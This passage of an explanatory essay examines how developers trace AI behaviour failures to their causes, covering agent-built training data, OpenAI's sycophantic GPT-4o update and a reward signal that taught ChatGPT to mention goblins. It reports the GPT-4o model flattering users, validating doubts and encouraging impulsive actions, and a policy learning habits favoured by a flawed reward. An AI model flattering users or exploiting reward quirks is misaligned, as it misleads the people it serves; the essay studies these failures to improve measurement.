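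The approach may also work for larger models. Claude Sonnet 5 looked for training data that would improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. The best dataset from more than 50 attempts had about 2,400 examples and brought the model's score in an automated behaviour audit to 65%, compared with 72% for the released version. Both scores cover only the ten failures the agents were trying to fix.

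Chen and colleagues point out that all of this requires a benchmark or an audit that measures the failure. If nobody has noticed a failure, the agents have nothing to improve. Explaining what a reward model favours could help developers decide what to measure, because it can reveal which behaviours a policy is likely to learn.

### The sycophantic GPT-4o update

OpenAI had no such measurement when it released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in April 2025. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. Two days after completing the release, OpenAI changed the model's system prompt to limit the damage, and the next day it began restoring the previous version.

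OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. Within days, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave more detail. The update had combined several changes, including more recent data, better use of memory about the user, and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial alone. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

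Suppose, for example, that the primary signal subtracts 1 point for flattery and each of three changes adds 0.4. With only one change, flattery scores −0.6, so testing the changes separately reveals no problem. With all three, it scores +0.2, and the policy learns to flatter. Removing any one of them would bring the score back to −0.2, so each passes the but-for test. An explanation that blamed only the thumbs ratings would be incomplete, but removing them would still fix the problem.

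The reward was plausibly at fault, since OpenAI had changed the reward signals just before the behaviour changed. But OpenAI had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, which can happen without any fault in the reward. Neither account reports a retraining run with one of the changes left out, which would have tested the explanation. OpenAI says only that the changes "may have played a part".

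Removing the new signal would have discarded useful information, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. OpenAI said it was instead revising how it collects and uses feedback, to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. The accounts don't show how a policy trained on the revised signals behaved.

OpenAI's immediate fix was to restore the previous version, which required knowing that the problem had started with the update but not why. Many of its other planned changes concerned testing. It would measure sycophancy before each release, treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release, and let some users try new versions early.

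These changes address the failure to notice the problem. Before the release, automated evaluations had looked good and a small group of users had liked the new model. Some expert testers had felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. A test for sycophancy would have been useful whichever reward signal had caused the problem.

### The goblins, and a cause found late

OpenAI found better evidence about the cause when it investigated the goblins in ChatGPT's metaphors. The Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. On average, a Nerdy response therefore contained about 78 times as many mentions as a response without that personality. The Nerdy reward favoured outputs with goblins or gremlins in 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI checked.

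Here the explanation did change the training. OpenAI removed the reward signal and filtered out training data containing the creature words. A general method might have reduced the habit too, but without the investigation OpenAI would have had little reason to suspect a reward for an optional personality.

But the explanation came too late for one model. OpenAI first measured the habit in November 2025, after releasing GPT-5.1, but found the cause only after GPT-5.4 came out. By then, it had already started training GPT-5.5, which mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI dealt with this in Codex, its coding tool, by adding an instruction against mentioning goblins, which it could have written without knowing what caused the habit.

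Mentions of goblins fell in GPT-5.4 after OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, but this is weak evidence that the reward signal caused the habit. If two-thirds of the mentions came from that personality, retiring it would have removed most of them whatever the cause. A stronger test would train one model without the reward signal, another on the filtered data and a third with neither change, then compare how often each mentions goblins. OpenAI's account, published in April 2026, reports no such comparison.
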